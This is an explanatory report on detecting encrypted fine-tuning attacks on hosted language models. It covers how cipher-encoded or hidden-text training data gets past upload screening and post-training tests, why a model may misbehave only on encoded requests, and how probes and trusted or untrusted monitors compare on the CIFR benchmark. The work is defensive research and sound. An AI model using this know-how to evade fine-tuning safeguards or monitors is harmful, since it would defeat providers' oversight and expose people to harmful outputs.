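# Detecting encrypted fine-tuning attacks on hosted language models

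## How hosted fine-tuning works and what an encrypted attack is

A large language model is a program that writes text by repeatedly predicting the next word or word fragment. The companies that build the most capable models usually keep them on their own machines and sell access over the internet. Many business customers want something narrower than the general model, such as answers in a fixed format, a house style or familiarity with a technical field. Several providers have therefore sold hosted fine-tuning, in which they train their model further on a customer's data. The customer uploads example questions with the answers it wants, the provider runs the training, and the customer uses the resulting model through the provider's interface without receiving a copy of it.

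Developers also train their models to refuse dangerous requests. Fine-tuning can undo this training, so providers filter the data that customers upload. An encrypted fine-tuning attack hides harmful training content in a cipher or inside ordinary text so that the filters do not detect it. The resulting model answers harmful requests encoded the same way, and it may still refuse those requests in plain English. *Covert Malicious Finetuning* (Halawi, Wei and colleagues, 2024) first demonstrated this attack on OpenAI's GPT-4. The fine-tuned model acted on harmful instructions 99% of the time, and dataset inspection, safety tests, and input and output filters all failed to catch the attack. In 2026, *Invisible Safety Threat* reported a version on GPT-4.1 that hides the content in ordinary-looking text.

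### One job, from upload to use

Take a company that sells kitchen appliances and wants an assistant for its support desk. It collects a few hundred past questions, pairs each with a good answer and saves the pairs in a file, one per line. OpenAI's *Supervised fine-tuning* guide sets the minimum at ten examples and recommends starting with 50. (OpenAI is now winding its service down. Microsoft's *Customize a model with fine-tuning* describes a similar one.)

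At upload, the provider has the whole file. It can check the format, screen the content of each example and reject the job, as in the check that Microsoft's *Safety evaluation for fine-tuning (preview)* describes. It can also examine the examples together, which matters because no single example in an encrypted attack has to look harmful, so screening each one alone can miss the attack.

The customer then picks a starting model and may adjust a few training settings, such as the number of passes over the data and the size of each update. In OpenAI's *Create fine-tuning job* reference, these settings default to automatic values. The starting model can be one that the customer fine-tuned earlier, so a provider that examines only the newest file may see only part of the data used to fine-tune the model.

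Training runs on the provider's machines and takes minutes to hours; the sample job record in OpenAI's guide spans about fifteen minutes. While training runs, the provider can inspect the model's internal state and alter the training, for instance by mixing its own examples of refusals into the customer's data. Both services also save a working copy of the model, called a checkpoint, after each pass over the data, and let the customer use the three most recent. Testing only the final model would miss the earlier checkpoints. When a customer pauses a job, Microsoft makes the resulting checkpoint available only after its safety evaluations finish.

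Once training ends, the provider has the dataset, the original model and the fine-tuned model, and can compare them. The auditing method in *Detecting Adversarial Fine-tuning with Auditing Agents* (2025) requires all three. OpenAI and Microsoft test the fine-tuned model at this point and block its release if too many of its answers fail. Ordinary test questions are in plain language, though, so a model that misbehaves only in encoded text can pass. To find the harmful behavior, a tester needs attack-specific elicitation, which means test inputs in the form that the training data suggests.

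After release, every request and answer still passes through the provider's machines, so the provider can screen both, block an answer or withdraw the model. Microsoft screens prompts and outputs in real time for some of the models it hosts if content filtering is on. A filter at this stage has the same trouble with ciphers as a filter at upload. The 2026 survey *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* lists four layers of defense: data screening, added safety examples, testing after training, and classifiers on the model's outputs.

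### What the training changes

Supervised fine-tuning is training on pairs of an input and a desired answer. For an input x and a desired answer y, the training process computes

loss = −log p(y | x)

where p(y | x) is the probability that the model currently gives to that answer. It then adjusts the model's weights, the billions of numbers that determine its behavior, to lower the average loss over the file. The calculation runs word by word. Suppose the appliance company's answer about a kettle continues with "vinegar", and the model gives that word a probability of 0.1. The word adds 2.3 to the loss. Once training has raised the probability to 0.8, it adds only 0.22. Nothing in the formula concerns safety, and the arithmetic is the same for a helpful answer, a harmful one or one in cipher.

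Refusal training can use the same method, with dangerous requests as the inputs and refusals as the desired answers. Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *When Safety Routing Breaks*, took two open models that already refused most harmful requests and trained them on 256 more examples of this kind. The rate of unsafe answers to a standard set of harmful requests fell from 6–7% to zero. Developers also train models on preferences between two answers. Both methods produce a learned tendency to refuse, which later training can change.

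Full fine-tuning changes all of a model's weights. Low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, keeps the original weights fixed and trains a small add-on called an adapter. A model stores its weights in large tables (matrices), and LoRA represents the change to a table as the product of two thin ones. For a table of 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, full fine-tuning adjusts about 16.8 million numbers. An adapter of rank 8 has one table of 4,096 by 8 and another of 8 by 4,096, for a total of 65,536 numbers, or about 0.4% as many. Microsoft says it fine-tunes with LoRA because LoRA makes training faster and cheaper. LoRA also helps defenders, because everything the model learned from the customer's data is in the adapter, separate from the original weights.

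Activations are the numbers a model computes internally while it processes text. Unlike the model's weights, they change with every input. At each layer, each word fragment has its own list of activations, typically thousands of numbers long. A probe is a small classifier that takes such a list and returns a score. In a toy version with three activations, a request might produce the list (0.2, −1.1, 3.0). A probe with weights (0, −1, 1) multiplies each activation by the matching weight and adds the results to get 4.1, which a standard formula converts to a 98% probability of harm. Because a probe works on the model's internal processing, it might pick up harm in a message that looks meaningless or innocent.

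### The defense problem

*Towards Safeguarding LLM Fine-tuning APIs against Cipher Attacks* (2025) defines the problem formally and introduces CIFR, a benchmark for comparing defenses. The attacker can upload any dataset of input–answer pairs and choose training settings such as the learning rate, which controls the size of each update. The attacker wants a fine-tuned model that gives harmful outputs. The provider must catch as many harmful datasets or requests as it can while keeping fine-tuning useful to legitimate customers.

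In this setting the attacker never receives the weights. *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety* (Qi, Zeng and colleagues, 2023) describes the same arrangement for commercial models, in which the vendor trains the model in its own private environment and gives the customer only remote access to the result. This makes the provider's task easier than that of a developer who publishes a model's weights, since the developer cannot monitor a downloaded model or switch it off.

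The problem is hard because the provider must still serve legitimate customers. Refusing any file with text the provider cannot read could stop many attacks, but it would also turn away honest customers whose data looks nothing like English. The legitimate jobs in CIFR, for example, include protein data, and a string of amino-acid letters can look as unlike English as a cipher does.

Two rates describe how well a detector performs. The detection rate is the share of attacks that it flags, so a detector that flags 40 out of 50 attacks has a detection rate of 80%. The false positive rate is the share of legitimate jobs or requests that it wrongly flags, so 10 out of 1,000 is 1%. Both rates are needed because a detector that flags everything has a detection rate of 100% but also a false positive rate of 100%. *Detecting Adversarial Fine-tuning with Auditing Agents* tests an auditing agent, which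 is a language model that uses tools to investigate a job and score its risk. The agent reached a detection rate of 50% at a false positive rate of 1%.

A detector's usefulness depends on how rare attacks are, as well as on its detection and false positive rates. Suppose a provider receives 10,000 jobs, of which 10 are attacks (invented numbers, since providers do not publish theirs). A detector that catches 50% of attacks and wrongly flags 1% of honest jobs would flag 5 attacks and about 100 honest jobs, so roughly one flag in 21 would be correct. That may be tolerable if a person reviews each flagged job, but much less so if the system bans customers automatically. The effect of false positives also depends on whether the detector judges jobs or individual requests. A 1% false positive rate on requests would block 1,000 messages a day for a customer whose assistant handles 100,000.

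Both rates depend on the threshold, the score above which the detector raises a flag. AUROC summarizes performance across all thresholds. It is the probability that a detector scores a random attack above a random legitimate job, so 0.5 is chance and 1.0 is perfect ranking. If three attacks score 0.9, 0.7 and 0.4 and two legitimate jobs score 0.6 and 0.2, the attack scores higher in five of the six possible pairs, for an AUROC of 0.83. A detector with a high AUROC can still have a poor detection rate at the low false positive rates that a commercial service needs, so it helps to check both AUROC and the detection rate at those levels.

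### Trusted and untrusted monitors

A provider can use a language model to monitor a fine-tuned model in use. The CIFR paper distinguishes trusted monitoring, in which an unmodified model inspects inputs and outputs, from untrusted monitoring, in which the fine-tuned model monitors itself.

The attacker has had no chance to tamper with a trusted monitor, but the monitor has not learned the attacker's cipher. It may detect that a message looks encoded and reject it for that reason, though this would also reject some unusual data from honest customers. If the harmful content is hidden in ordinary-looking text, the monitor may find nothing unusual. The fine-tuned model learned the cipher during training, so it can in principle decode the message and classify it as harmful. But the attacker chose the training data, and could have included examples that corrupt the model's classifications.

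Neither option was consistently reliable in the CIFR paper's tests. On one hidden-text format, a trusted monitor explicitly told to watch for ciphers missed more than half of the harmful messages, while the fine-tuned model caught 87%. The 87% figure probably overstates how well untrusted monitoring works, because the attack datasets in that test were designed only to produce harmful answers, not to fool the monitor. An adaptive attacker, who knows the defense and designs the attack around it, would have reason to do both.

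The provider trains a probe's classifier and keeps it out of the attacker's reach, but the classifier reads activations from the fine-tuned model, which the attacker's data has shaped.

### Openly harmful data and accidental loss of refusals

A fine-tuning job can weaken a model's safety without being an encrypted attack. A customer may upload harmful examples in plain language, or upload harmless ones that unintentionally stop the model from refusing some requests.

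| | Openly harmful data | Encrypted attack | Harmless data |
|---|---|---|---|
| What a reader finds in the file | Harmful requests with compliant answers | Encoded or ordinary-looking text | Ordinary task examples |
| How the fine-tuned model handles harmful requests in plain language | Often complies | May still refuse | May comply more often than before |
| What the customer wants | Harmful answers | Harmful answers | A better model for its task |

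Openly harmful data is, in principle, the easiest of these to catch. *From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring* (2026) notes that toxicity detectors can filter out explicitly harmful examples but tend to miss harmless ones that happen to weaken safety. Some examples fall between the two. Qi and colleagues showed that a customer can write readable examples with no toxic content that still push a model toward unconditional obedience.

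Accidental loss is well documented, although its size varies widely. In 2023 Qi and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo on Alpaca, a public collection of everyday instructions. They then measured how often an automated judge gave the model's responses to harmful requests the worst possible score. The rate rose from 5.5% before fine-tuning to 31.8% after, the largest effect they found with harmless data. For Llama-2-7b-Chat, an open model, the rate rose from 0.3% to 16.1% with the same dataset.

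Guo and colleagues report much larger effects. Full fine-tuning of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on only 100 Alpaca examples raised the share of harmful requests that got unsafe answers from 6.2% to 75.4%. Training on the 100 examples that conflicted least with safety, by one measure, still raised it to 52.7%. But the same kind of training cut the model's score on MMLU, a broad exam of general knowledge, from 68.6% to 55.0%. A paying customer would probably not accept that drop, so these runs may be harsher than typical commercial ones.

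The LoRA results are likely a better guide to hosted services. With LoRA, 100 examples left the rate of unsafe answers at 2.4%, slightly below where it started, and MMLU scores barely changed. After 5,000 examples the rate was 44.8%, compared with only 9.1% for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, the other model in the study. *RefusalGuard* (2026) likewise found that LoRA training on school mathematics problems substantially weakened refusals in two small open models, though less than harmful data did. All of these recent figures come from models far smaller than the leading commercial ones, and it is unclear how well they apply to those larger models.

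Evidence suggests that fine-tuning makes a model less likely to refuse harmful requests, even though it still recognizes them as harmful. *DataShield* (2026) concludes that harmless fine-tuning leaves a model's perception of harmfulness intact but makes it more compliant overall. Guo and colleagues reach a similar view from the model's activations, where a refusal signal still builds up through the layers but a stronger compliance signal overtakes it. When they copied the safer model's final-layer activations into the weakened model, they recovered 96.9% of the gap between the two signals. This is weaker evidence than the speed at which refusals return, because the final layer largely determines the next word whatever caused the change. Ten refusal examples returned the rate of unsafe answers to zero after a 100-example fine-tuning run, and 50 were enough after a 5,000-example run.

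Accidental loss of refusals mostly confuses efforts to detect encrypted attacks. A test that looks for missing refusals in plain language could flag the appliance company, whose model now refuses slightly less than it should, and pass an attacker whose model still refuses every harmful request in English. The right responses also differ, since the appliance company needs a warning and perhaps a few dozen refusal examples in its next training run, while the attacker's model should not be released.

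## Screening uploaded data and testing the finished model

OpenAI and Microsoft check a fine-tuning job when the customer uploads the training file and again when training ends. Both checks make the crudest attacks harder, but encoded content can get past them.

### OpenAI's checks

OpenAI's fine-tuning guide does not describe any screening of uploads, but customers have run into it. In *Fine-tuning blocked*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, a customer quotes an error message according to which OpenAI's moderation system blocked a file because it had "too many examples that violate OpenAI's usage policies" or because it was an attempt to create outputs that would violate them. The phrase "too many" suggests that OpenAI tolerates a few flagged examples. The customer insisted that the data was clean, saying that the same file had trained GPT-3.5 without problems and that OpenAI's public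 moderation model had flagged none of it, even at a threshold of 0.001 on a scale from 0 to 1. If that is right, OpenAI screens uploads with something other than its public moderation model. Outsiders cannot check this because the data is not public.

OpenAI documents its test of the finished model in more detail. The test covers 13 categories, including violence, hate, sexual content, instructions for self-harm, propaganda, sensitive data and "illicit" advice such as how to shoplift. Each category has its own pass threshold. If too many test examples in a category fail, OpenAI blocks deployment and tells the customer which categories failed, so the customer can retrain with better data. The guide does not give the thresholds or the number of test examples. According to OpenAI's *Safety checks* page, the company runs such checks on all fine-tuned models.

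In a customer's log from February 2026, posted as *Fine-tuning job fails after 3 retries during moderation eval refusals_v3*, file validation took seven seconds and training took 47 minutes. OpenAI then began evaluating the model against its usage policies, and 11 minutes later the evaluation hit an internal error. After two more attempts, the job failed, although the model already existed. OpenAI appears to withhold a model that has not passed the evaluation, even when the error is in the evaluation itself.

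Results can also change over time. In *Fine tuned model failing on safety evals*, a customer reports that a dataset that once passed the test later failed it with the same settings and random seed. A reply in the thread says OpenAI rolled out an update to prevent this.

### Microsoft's checks

Microsoft documents its checks on both the uploaded data and the finished model. Before training starts, it evaluates the data for violence, sexual content, self-harm, and hate and unfairness. If it finds harmful content above a set severity level, the job fails and the customer gets a message listing the categories responsible. The check builds on Microsoft's content filtering system, which grades text in each category as safe, low, medium or high. The default threshold for filtering on deployed models is medium, but Microsoft does not say in its documentation for the fine-tuning check which level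 applies there.

Even when the data is plain text, fraud and malware do not clearly fit any of the four categories, whereas OpenAI's "illicit" category covers advice on illegal acts in general.

After training, Microsoft simulates a conversation with the fine-tuned model and looks for harmful answers in the same four categories. If the model produces them above an acceptable rate, the customer cannot deploy it and again learns which categories it failed. Microsoft does not charge for a job that fails either check.

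Microsoft tests the fine-tuned model with its built-in safety metrics, so the test probably resembles the company's general safety evaluations. In those, according to Microsoft, one GPT-4o model generates adversarial prompts and another labels the severity of the answers. The overall score is the defect rate, the percentage of answers with undesired content. Microsoft does not publish the defect rate at which a fine-tuned model fails the test.

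Microsoft introduced these checks when it announced fine-tuning for GPT-4. The documentation still labels them a preview and lists only GPT-4 and two versions of GPT-4o. A newer Microsoft guide covering GPT-4.1 also mentions safety evaluations, so the company appears to have kept testing newer models.

### What the checks stop, and what they cost

The openly harmful version of the attack used to be very cheap. In a January 2024 policy brief, Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI (HAI) reported that ten training examples and less than $0.20 were enough to compromise the safeguards of GPT-3.5 Turbo. The resulting model complied with a wide range of harmful requests, including for malware and hate speech.

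Upload screening works well against a file of ten plainly harmful examples, because the provider can run a classifier over it in moments and reject it before spending anything on training. If some examples get through, the resulting model is likely to misbehave in plain English, and the provider can test the finished model for that. Qi and colleagues used readable, non-toxic examples to push a model toward unconditional obedience. A toxicity classifier is unlikely to flag such examples, but the trained model would probably fail a test of its answers. An attacker who wants to avoid both checks also has to teach the model a code, which generally takes more data and skill.

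Neither provider publishes a detection rate or a false positive rate for its checks, so it is hard to say how well they work in practice. Customer complaints show that false positives can block legitimate training jobs. Ayala (2025), in *RAI checks when training a fine-tuned model in Azure AI*, described a job that failed because Microsoft had flagged 70 items for violence. The organization was building a classifier and considered the flagged examples essential. It already had Microsoft's approval to modify the content filters on its deployed models, but customers cannot change the thresholds of the fine-tuning checks.

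Cohen (2024) describes a similar problem with training data that included film and television dialogue in *OpenAI Finetuning failed RAI checks, but moderation API didn't*. Cohen removed every conversation that OpenAI's moderation tool flagged, but the remaining data still failed Microsoft's check for violence. The mismatch may be smaller than it looks, because Cohen's script sets a strict threshold of 0.001 but never applies it, so it removed only what OpenAI's tool flagged at its default settings. Still, a customer can clean a dataset in good faith with one company's classifier and have another company reject it.

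These complaints limit how far a provider can tighten its screening. A lower severity threshold would reject more film dialogue and more training data for content moderators, but it would catch little of the text that the classifier cannot interpret.

### Why encoded content gets through

A content classifier learns from labeled examples which words, phrases and contexts go with violence or self-harm. Microsoft trained and tested its text classifiers on eight languages (English, German, Japanese, Spanish, French, Italian, Portuguese and Chinese) and warns that accuracy may vary in others. A cipher is further from this training data than any natural language. Encoded text has none of the patterns that the classifier associates with harm, so the classifier will probably score it "safe". Microsoft's scale has no level for text that the classifier cannot interpret.

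A classifier may interpret every sentence of an ordinary text correctly and still miss harmful content hidden inside it, so training the classifier on more languages would not help.

Another weakness arises in testing the finished model, because the provider chooses the questions. Microsoft says it tests fine-tuned models with the same approach it uses for its base models. That approach is suited to catching a general loss of refusals, but base models haven't been trained on the customer's code, so there is no reason for a test designed for them to include questions written in that code. OpenAI's guide likewise describes testing in fixed categories and mentions no questions based on the customer's own data.

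Asking more plain-language test questions does not help a provider detect a fine-tuned model that gives harmful answers only to encoded requests. The chance of seeing a harmful answer stays near zero whether the provider asks 300 questions or 300,000, and only prompts designed to trigger the specific attack would raise it. By comparison, if a model gave harmful answers to 1% of plain-language questions, the chance that 300 questions would produce at least one harmful answer is 1 − 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 95%.

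In experiments, the cipher attacks in *Detecting Adversarial Fine-tuning with Auditing Agents* got past both the screening of uploaded data and the tests of the finished model, as Halawi and colleagues' attack on GPT-4 had.

### The limit on judging items one at a time

A provider could catch some attacks with a better classifier, perhaps one that decodes common ciphers or flags any text that looks odd. But per-item detection, meaning any method that judges each training example or request alone, has a mathematical limit that no improvement to the classifier can overcome.

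Let P(x) be the probability that a random item from a legitimate customer is x, and let Q(x) be the same probability for an attacker. A test of single items amounts to a set F of items that it flags. Its false positive rate is P(F), the total probability of the flagged items under P, and its detection rate is Q(F). So

detection rate − false positive rate = Q(F) − P(F) = Σ [Q(x) − P(x)], summed over the items x in F

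To make this sum as large as possible, the test should flag every item that is more common among attackers than among legitimate customers, and no others. Flagging an item that is more common among legitimate customers would add a negative term. Therefore

Q(F) − P(F) ≤ Σ [Q(x) − P(x)], summed over the items where Q(x) > P(x)

= ½ Σ |Q(x) − P(x)|, summed over all items

The last step works because P and Q each add up to 1, so the positive differences between them balance the negative ones and make up half of the total absolute difference. The quantity in the last line is the total variation distance between P and Q. It is 0 when they are identical and 1 when they have no items in common. The bound also covers tests that flag some items at random, since each term is then weighted by the probability that the test flags that item.

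For example, suppose items come in three kinds. Legitimate customers send 70% A, 20% B and 10% C, while the attacker sends 50% A, 20% B and 30% C. The total variation distance is ½ × (0.2 + 0 + 0.2) = 0.2. A test that flags every C has a detection rate of 30% and a false positive rate of 10%. The difference between these rates is 0.2, so the test reaches the bound.

At the low false positive rates that a commercial service needs, detection can be worse than the bound suggests. With a false positive rate of 1%, the bound allows a detection rate of up to 21%, but the best test in this example, which flags one C in ten at random, detects only 3% of the attacker's items.

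Content classifiers miss simple ciphers because they test for harm rather than unusual text, not because of the limit. Encoded text looks very different from most customers' data, so the distance between the two distributions is large and a good test exists. A test for unusual text would do better, although legitimate data such as protein sequences would cause false positives. The limit matters most for attacks that closely imitate legitimate items. As Q approaches P, the distance shrinks toward zero, and every test of single items gets closer to flagging items at random.

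*Fundamental limitations in defending LLM finetuning APIs* (Davies, Winsor and colleagues, 2025), a NeurIPS paper from the UK AI Security Institute and collaborators, showed that attacks made only of individually harmless items can get answers to harmful multiple-choice questions through OpenAI's fine-tuning service. These attacks can also evade a stronger monitor that caught other attacks.

A set of items can reveal an attack even when each item is harmless. For example, suppose a legitimate customer tosses two fair coins independently, while the attacker's second coin always copies the first.

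| Result | Independent coins | Second coin copies the first |
|---|---|---|
| Heads, heads | 25% | 50% |
| Heads, tails | 25% | 0% |
| Tails, heads | 25% | 0% |
| Tails, tails | 25% | 50% |

Each coin alone comes up heads half the time for both the attacker and the customer. The total variation distance for a single coin is therefore zero, and no test of single coins can distinguish the two. For the pair, the distance is ½. A test that flags matching coins catches the attacker every time and wrongly flags the customer half the time. If the provider sees ten pairs and flags only when all ten match, it still catches the attacker every time, and its false positive rate falls to 1 in 1,024.

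### Judging datasets, models and accounts

The simplest way to judge a whole dataset is to count the flags on its items. In the example with three kinds of item, a test that flags every C is weak on single items. But if each dataset has 100 items and the provider rejects any dataset with 20 or more flags, the provider would catch about 99% of the attacker's datasets and wrongly reject about 0.2% of legitimate ones. OpenAI's error message about "too many examples" suggests that OpenAI already counts roughly this way.

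These figures assume that the items in a dataset are independent, which is often untrue of real customers' data. A company training a violence classifier may have violent text in most of its examples, so its whole dataset looks unusual. Counting also doesn't help if testing single items gives no information, as with the coins. The provider then has to look for relationships between examples without knowing in advance which ones matter.

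Attacks may be detectable in whole datasets. A working attack must leave some statistical difference between the attacker's datasets and legitimate ones, because training on statistically identical datasets would produce the same models. Suppose, to use invented numbers, that 90% of an attacker's datasets produce a model that answers harmful requests in the attacker's code, and that 0.1% of legitimate datasets do. A test that trains a model on each dataset and tries the code on it would then detect 90% of the attacker's datasets, with a false positive rate of 0.1%. By the same bound as before, the total variation distance between the two kinds of dataset must be at least 0.899. However, the provider cannot simply run this test, because it does not know the code.

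Examining the trained model directly may also help, because training combines weak evidence from many examples into one set of weights. If the model has learned a code, an investigator may be able to uncover it by asking the right questions or inspecting the model's activations.

An account's history gives the provider a longer record than any single job. OpenAI already judges accounts this way for ordinary use of GPT-5. According to its *Safety checks* page, OpenAI sorts requests by risk, and an organization that repeatedly exceeds the high-risk threshold gets errors and a warning email. If the requests continue, usually for more than seven days, OpenAI cuts off the organization's access to GPT-5. It can also restrict individual users of a customer's application, each marked by a safety identifier, if their biology or chemistry requests look suspicious. Both measures depend on recognizing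 risky requests, so they may miss encoded ones.

An account's history of failed fine-tuning jobs could help detect an attack even when the successful job looks clean. Both providers tell customers which categories failed, and Microsoft doesn't charge for failed jobs, so an attacker can revise a file and try again at little cost. The provider can spot this pattern only if it keeps suitable records. Microsoft says its evaluations retain only the final verdict on whether the model is deployable, which protects customers' data but leaves investigators little to compare. Honest customers can also fail repeatedly, as Cohen did while trying to clean up film dialogue, so repeated failures justify a closer look more than an automatic ban.

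## Activation probes and the CIFR benchmark

Once a fine-tuned model is in use, the provider can monitor its activations as well as its inputs and outputs. The model must decode an encoded request internally to give a useful answer, so a probe may be able to detect the harmful content in the activations.

The limit on per-item detection covers only tests of the text alone, so it does not rule out probes, even though they judge one request at a time. Activations depend on both the text and the model's weights, and the weights reflect what the model learned from the attacker's whole dataset. The same text can therefore produce very different activations in the original model and in a model that has learned the code.

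*Towards Safeguarding LLM Fine-tuning APIs against Cipher Attacks*, the August 2025 paper behind the CIFR benchmark, tested probes against encrypted attacks.

### What CIFR contains

CIFR, short for Cipher Fine-tuning Robustness, is a set of fine-tuning jobs, some legitimate and some attacks, with separate test prompts for each. The six main legitimate jobs cover three common uses. Two teach general chat and instruction-following, two teach specialist knowledge about proteins, and two are distillation jobs, which train a model on a stronger model's answers. CIFR also has 57 smaller distillation jobs, one for each subject in the MMLU exam. Each legitimate model gets test prompts for its own task and some harmful requests in plain English, because an honest customer's users may still send such requests.

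The seven attacks use encodings labeled ASCII, Keyed Polybius, StartSpeak, EndSpeak and WALNUT50, 51 and 52. StartSpeak and EndSpeak hide their content in ordinary-looking text, while the other five produce visibly encoded text. CIFR originally included two other, more secure ciphers, but the researchers dropped them because the model failed to give harmful answers in either. They chose the 70-billion-parameter version of Meta's Llama 3.1 partly because they found that small models reason poorly in a cipher. More capable models will probably be able to learn more encodings.

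An attacker can always invent a new encoding, so a useful detector has to work on encodings it was not trained on. The researchers therefore trained the probe on only four of the seven attacks. They held out WALNUT52 and EndSpeak as new members of familiar families, and Keyed Polybius as a new family. Keyed Polybius is a weaker test than it sounds, because the CIFR paper elsewhere puts it in the same broad class as WALNUT and ASCII.

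### How the probe works

Llama 3.1 70B has 80 layers and computes 8,192 activations for each token (a word or word fragment) at every layer. The researchers fine-tuned a separate copy of the model on each dataset, ran test prompts through the copies and recorded the activations of the last token at layer 32. A token's activations depend only on that token and the text before it, so only the last token's activations can reflect the whole prompt. Most middle layers worked about equally well, and performance fell only near the start and end of the network.

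The probe turns the list of activations h into a probability of harm:

p = 1 / (1 + e^−(w·h + b))

Here w holds the probe's 8,192 weights, w·h is the weighted sum of the activations, and b is a constant. Training adjusts w and b so that p is close to 1 for harmful prompts and close to 0 for harmless ones.

The researchers trained a single probe on activations from many fine-tuned models. They consider this key to its performance on new ciphers. To see why, suppose the probe reads only two activations. The first is high for harmful requests in every model, while the second happens to be high in the ASCII attack and in an honest customer's protein model.

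| Request | First activation | Second activation | Probe A: w = (0, 2), b = −3 | Probe B: w = (3, 0), b = −3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful, ASCII model | 2 | 3 | 95% | 95% |
| Harmful, WALNUT model | 2 | 0 | 5% | 95% |
| Harmless, protein model | 0 | 3 | 95% | 5% |
| Harmless, chat model | 0 | 0 | 5% | 5% |

If the training data came only from the ASCII and chat models, probes A and B would look equally good. But A misses the WALNUT attack and flags the protein customer, so training data from all four models would favor B. Using a single probe for all jobs also saves a provider with thousands of customers from having to train a new one for each.

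The provider must then choose how to use the probability. With a single threshold of 50%, it would reject every request that scores higher. With two thresholds, say 30% and 90%, it could reject requests above 90%, allow those below 30% and send the rest to a person or a more expensive classifier. Suppose a request to the chat model has a first activation of 1.2. Probe B computes 3 × 1.2 − 3 = 0.6, which corresponds to a probability of 65%. The provider would reject this request under the single threshold and send it for review under the pair.

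### Results against other monitors

The researchers compared the probe with three other monitors: OpenAI's moderation classifier, a trusted monitor (a Claude Sonnet model from October 2024), and the fine-tuned model itself, prompted to judge whether its own input was safe. The table gives the detection rate for each attack.

| Encoding | In probe's training data? | Moderation classifier | Separate Claude model | Fine-tuned model | Probe |
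|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ASCII | Yes | 0.000 | 1.000 | 0.999 | 1.000 |
| WALNUT50 | Yes | 0.000 | 1.000 | 0.997 | 1.000 |
| WALNUT51 | Yes | 0.000 | 1.000 | 0.998 | 1.000 |
| StartSpeak | Yes | 0.000 | 0.458 | 0.874 | 1.000 |
| WALNUT52 | No | 0.000 | 1.000 | 0.997 | 0.968 |
| EndSpeak | No | 0.002 | 0.807 | 0.885 | 0.993 |
| Keyed Polybius | No | 0.000 | 1.000 | 0.997 | 0.995 |

The moderation classifier caught almost nothing. On visibly encoded text, the two language models did about as well as the probe, and on WALNUT52 they did better. Both had instructions to watch for encoded messages, so they may have flagged these prompts just for looking encoded. The probe outperformed them mainly on the hidden text of StartSpeak and EndSpeak, where both language models missed more than a tenth of the requests. The Claude model in this test is now two years old, and a 2026 model might do better.

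The abstract of the CIFR paper reports that the probe's detection accuracy is over 99%, which is true of the average across all seven attacks (99.4%). The average for the three held-out attacks is 98.5%, and the lowest score is 96.8%, on WALNUT52. Oddly, the probe had trained on the family with the lowest score, and the researchers do not explain this result.

How much a 3.2% miss rate matters depends on how the provider responds to flags. If misses are independent and the provider only blocks individual requests, an attacker who sends 50 harmful requests has about an 80% chance of getting at least one past the probe. But the probe would almost certainly flag at least one of the first three, so a provider that suspends the model for review after one flag would limit the damage far more.

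That policy works only if false positives are rare. The paper plots the probe's false positive rates at different thresholds and describes them as "low to moderate." It also reports that the probe had lower rates of both false positives and false negatives than the other monitors. Its clearest figures are for accuracy on legitimate jobs, where the probe scored between 0.996 and 1.000. On LIMA, a general chat dataset, the probe scored 1.000, the separate Claude model 0.830, and the fine-tuned model 0.860. Accuracy is only a rough guide to false positives, because the tests of legitimate models also include harmful requests in plain English. If all the errors at 0.996 accuracy were false alarms on harmless prompts, the false positive rate would be at least 0.4%, or 400 flags a day for a customer whose assistant handles 100,000 messages daily. Suspending a model after one flag would then be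 far too harsh.

### Whether the probe detects harm

A high score on CIFR does not prove that the probe detects harmful content. Every encoded prompt in the benchmark is harmful, because the researchers left harmless use of an attack model undefined. A probe that flagged all encoded text could also score very well. The protein jobs are some evidence against this explanation, since their text is also unusual and the probe rarely flagged it. A better test would use text from an honest customer who writes in a private shorthand or a compact data format.

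A probe trained only on plain text had limited success on unfamiliar ciphers. Adding one family of encodings to its training data improved detection dramatically, and each further family helped a little more. Adding encoded examples would have helped whether the probe learned a representation of harm that does not depend on the cipher, as the researchers conclude, or simply learned what encoded text looks like inside the model.

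The researchers also looked for other directions in the activations that separate harmful from harmless prompts. A direction is a particular weighting of the activations, like w in the formula. After fitting a probe, they removed the part of the activations it used and fitted a new probe to what was left, repeating this 500 times. In the toy example, removing the first activation would leave only the second, which is useless for detecting harm. In Llama 3.1 70B, the AUROC barely fell for about 100 rounds and stayed above chance until around round 300. The researchers contrast this with earlier work that had traced refusal to a single direction.

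This could make probes harder to evade, since an attacker who suppressed the signal in one direction would leave it in many others. But a single probe can also miss harm represented in a direction it does not use, so a provider may want several. Some of the 100 directions may not represent harm at all, because the attack prompts and harmless prompts also differ in format, topic and the model that processed them, and any of these differences could help a probe tell them apart.

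He, Sel and colleagues (2026) provide stronger evidence in *Segment-Level Coherence for Robust Harmful Intent Probing in LLMs*. They trained a probe on the original Llama 3.1 8B and applied it, unchanged, to copies that had each learned one of five ciphers, three of which are also in CIFR. Before the models learned the ciphers, the probe's AUROC on encoded text was about 0.60, not far above chance. Afterward it rose to 0.989, close to the 0.999 it reached on plain text. Only the model had changed, so the probe was probably responding to decoded content rather than to the look of the text. They describe 0.989 as a minimum in one place and a maximum in another, so the spread across the five ciphers is unclear.

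This result seems to conflict with CIFR's finding that a probe needs encoded examples in its training data. Differences between the probes may explain this. The probe that He and colleagues used combines activations from many layers and token positions, covers the model's answers as well as the requests, and focuses on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons rather than harm in general. Ordinary fine-tuning may also have little effect on probes. *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (2026) found that probes trained on four base models carry over to chat and reasoning models built from those models.

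Even a probe that responds to decoded content may be detecting alarming words rather than harmful intent. *False Sense of Security* (Wang, Wei and colleagues, 2025) argues that probes mostly learn such surface patterns. On Llama 3.1 70B, the model used in CIFR, the paper's probes were over 99% accurate on new examples from their training datasets but caught between 0.4% and 16.7% of harmful requests from two unfamiliar datasets. In tests on smaller models, probes still labeled most requests harmful after the researchers replaced the harmful part with something harmless and kept the grammar the same. These probes also flagged 40–80% of harmless questions that contained alarming words, such as how to "kill" a computer process.

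Wang and colleagues did not test ciphers, and their main experiments used each model's last layer. CIFR's probe also did worse near the end of the network. Their results still expose a gap in CIFR, which varies the encoding much more than the kind of harmful request. All of CIFR's harmful test requests come from AdvBench, a public collection and one of the two on which Wang and colleagues' probes failed. A provider would want to know how well a probe handles a new cipher and a new kind of request together.

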